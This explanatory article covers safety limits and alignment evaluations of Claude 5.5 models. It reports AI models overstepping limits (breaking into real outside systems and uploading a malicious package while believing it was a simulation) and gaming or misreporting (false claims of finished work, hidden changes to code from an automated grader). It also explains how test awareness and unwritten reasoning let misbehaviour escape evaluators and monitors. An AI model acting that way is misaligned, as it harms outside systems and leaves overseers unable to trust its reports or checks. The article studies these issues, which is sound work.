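Sonnet 5.5 has tighter limits because it is much more capable at hacking. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits…* that Anthropic considers the model's cybersecurity abilities comparable to those of Opus 5. When a user sends Sonnet 5.5 a higher-risk request, the weaker Sonnet 5 answers instead, and the user can see the switch. Sonnet 5.5 is the first Sonnet with this arrangement.

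Stricter filters and more cautious models usually block more attacks, but also more legitimate work. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against *jailbreaks* (attempts to get around a model's restrictions) while it works on reducing wrongly blocked requests. An attack that gets through does less harm with a model that completes 3.3% of the challenges, so there is less reason to risk wrongly blocking defenders.

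The low price partly weakens this reasoning. An attacker can tell whether an exploit has worked, so many cheap attempts can make up for a low success rate, as in the example of 40 attempts. Anthropic therefore has good reason to keep blocking attack techniques on Haiku, even though most attempts would fail.

These are the protections on the three 5.5 models and Haiku 4.5:

| Model | Chemical and biological protections | Cybersecurity filters |
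|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 | Looser than on Haiku 5.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | CB-1, same as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | More defensive work allowed than on Sonnet 5.5, penetration testing blocked |
| Sonnet 5.5 | CB-1, same as Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 answers higher-risk requests |
| Opus 5.5 | CB-1, plus limits on some biology research | Same policy as Opus 5, with a wider margin against jailbreaks |

A security team that moves from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 gets a more capable model, but one that may block requests Haiku 4.5 accepted.

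### Why misaligned behaviour needs its own tests

*Misaligned* behaviour is behaviour the developer did not intend, such as deceiving a user or doing damage to finish a task. Lower capability limits the harm a model can cause if it misbehaves, but doesn't make misbehaviour less likely. Anthropic acknowledges that a less capable model can still pose this kind of risk.

Anthropic's smaller models have not been consistently more or less aligned than its larger ones. Haiku 4.5 had a lower overall rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated assessment than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. But Anthropic found Sonnet 5 less aligned than its stronger Opus and Mythos models, and rated the model's alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnets, though still very low.

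When Anthropic assessed Opus 5 in July 2026, it noted that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had rated very low. It also checked Opus 5 for new worrying behaviour and found none. That check was essential because a model with the same abilities as Fable 5 could still use them differently.

For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic likewise did more than compare capabilities. Among other checks, it tested whether the model could carry out a hidden harmful task without an automated monitor noticing. The model almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning.

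### Why the rating is "low" instead of "very low"

Anthropic rates the risk of Haiku 5.5 causing catastrophic harm through unintended behaviour as low. Anthropic's usual rating was "very low" until August 2026, when it raised the estimate in its Risk Report after incidents during cybersecurity testing. Its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty following those incidents.

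Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. It analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the behaviour, but judged it misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

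The incidents took place before Haiku 5.5 came out and are not evidence that it behaves worse than earlier models. Sonnet 5's risk rating was "very low" in June and Haiku 5.5's was "low" in October, but Anthropic had raised its general risk estimate in between. Opus 5.5 is also rated "low".

The rating is a judgement in words, with no published probability. "Low" could cover different levels of risk, so the rating is more useful for following Anthropic's view over time than for comparing Claude with another company's models. It also concerns catastrophes, and doesn't measure how often Haiku will misreport its work or take a shortcut in an ordinary task.

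### Honesty

For ordinary tasks, honesty results are more informative. Anthropic's Transparency Hub includes a set of them for Sonnet 5.5 but none for Haiku 5.5. It also has no comparison of the two Haikus on misaligned behaviour or awareness of being tested, and refers readers to the system card for the complete published results. The Sonnet tests still give a good idea of what Anthropic means by honesty:

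| Behaviour | Test | Result for Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading users | Another AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight behaviours, including lying, flattery and false claims of finished work | Better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight |
| Making up facts | Questions on 41 subjects without web access | More right answers than Sonnet 5, and slightly more wrong ones |
| Giving in to pressure | MASK, a public test of whether a model will state something it believes is false | Held to its beliefs more often than Opus 5.5, less often than Sonnet 5 |
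| Using a ready-made answer without saying so | Programming tasks with the solution within reach on the computer | Less often than Sonnet 5, slightly less often than Opus 5.5 |
| Leaving out hidden changes | Summaries of sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from an automated grader | Mentioned the changes 96.2% of the time |

The ranking changes from test to test. Opus 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5.5 on most of the misleading behaviours but gave in to pressure more often, and the older Sonnet 5 resisted pressure best of the three. Neither the larger nor the newer model always did better, so readers can't infer Haiku 5.5's honesty from Sonnet's results or assume that it improved on Haiku 4.5 in every respect.

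False claims of finished work are a particular concern with Haiku because it often works as a subagent. If Haiku's report to Opus wrongly lists a file as updated, Opus may base its next step on that error. Developers can guard against this with a program that checks whether the file has changed.

The last test in the table is encouraging but narrow. Sonnet 5.5 left out the hidden changes in 3.8% of its summaries. The model received records of sessions in which the changes had already been made, so the result measures whether it reports such changes, not how often it would make them itself.

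### Awareness of being tested

Many alignment tests work only if the model treats the situation as real. Anthropic had trouble with this on Haiku 4.5. It had tested earlier models on three families of extreme scenarios designed to tempt them into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's explanation, in the Haiku 4.5 system card, of why it would not report full results for these scenarios.

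In many of these tests, across all three families, Haiku 4.5 wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Since the scenarios were variants of only three stories, Anthropic expected that the model often recognised them even when it didn't say so. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results as a guide to real situations of that kind.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in 5% of the tests it mistakes for real use. The measured rate of misbehaviour would be 0.5%. In actual use, if the model never suspected it was being tested, the rate would be 5%, ten times as high.

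In the cybersecurity incidents, the models made the opposite mistake. They treated real systems as part of a simulation and did things they might have avoided if they had believed the systems were real. Awareness of tests can therefore make a model look safer than it is, and the model can also become less safe if it mistakes a real situation for a test.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique on the online forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated how often that model recognised tests. It also points out that a monitor reading a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model does not write down. Finally, it objects that most of the AI models judging the results came from the same family as the model being tested, so they may share its blind spots and therefore agree with one another.

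The essay concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts on Opus 4.8 were more confident than its methods justified, but it does not call the model unsafe. Its objections would also apply to Haiku 5.5 wherever Anthropic used the same methods. The point about written reasoning matters especially for a small model meant for quick answers, because at low effort Haiku often writes no reasoning, and a monitor can then check only its answers and actions.
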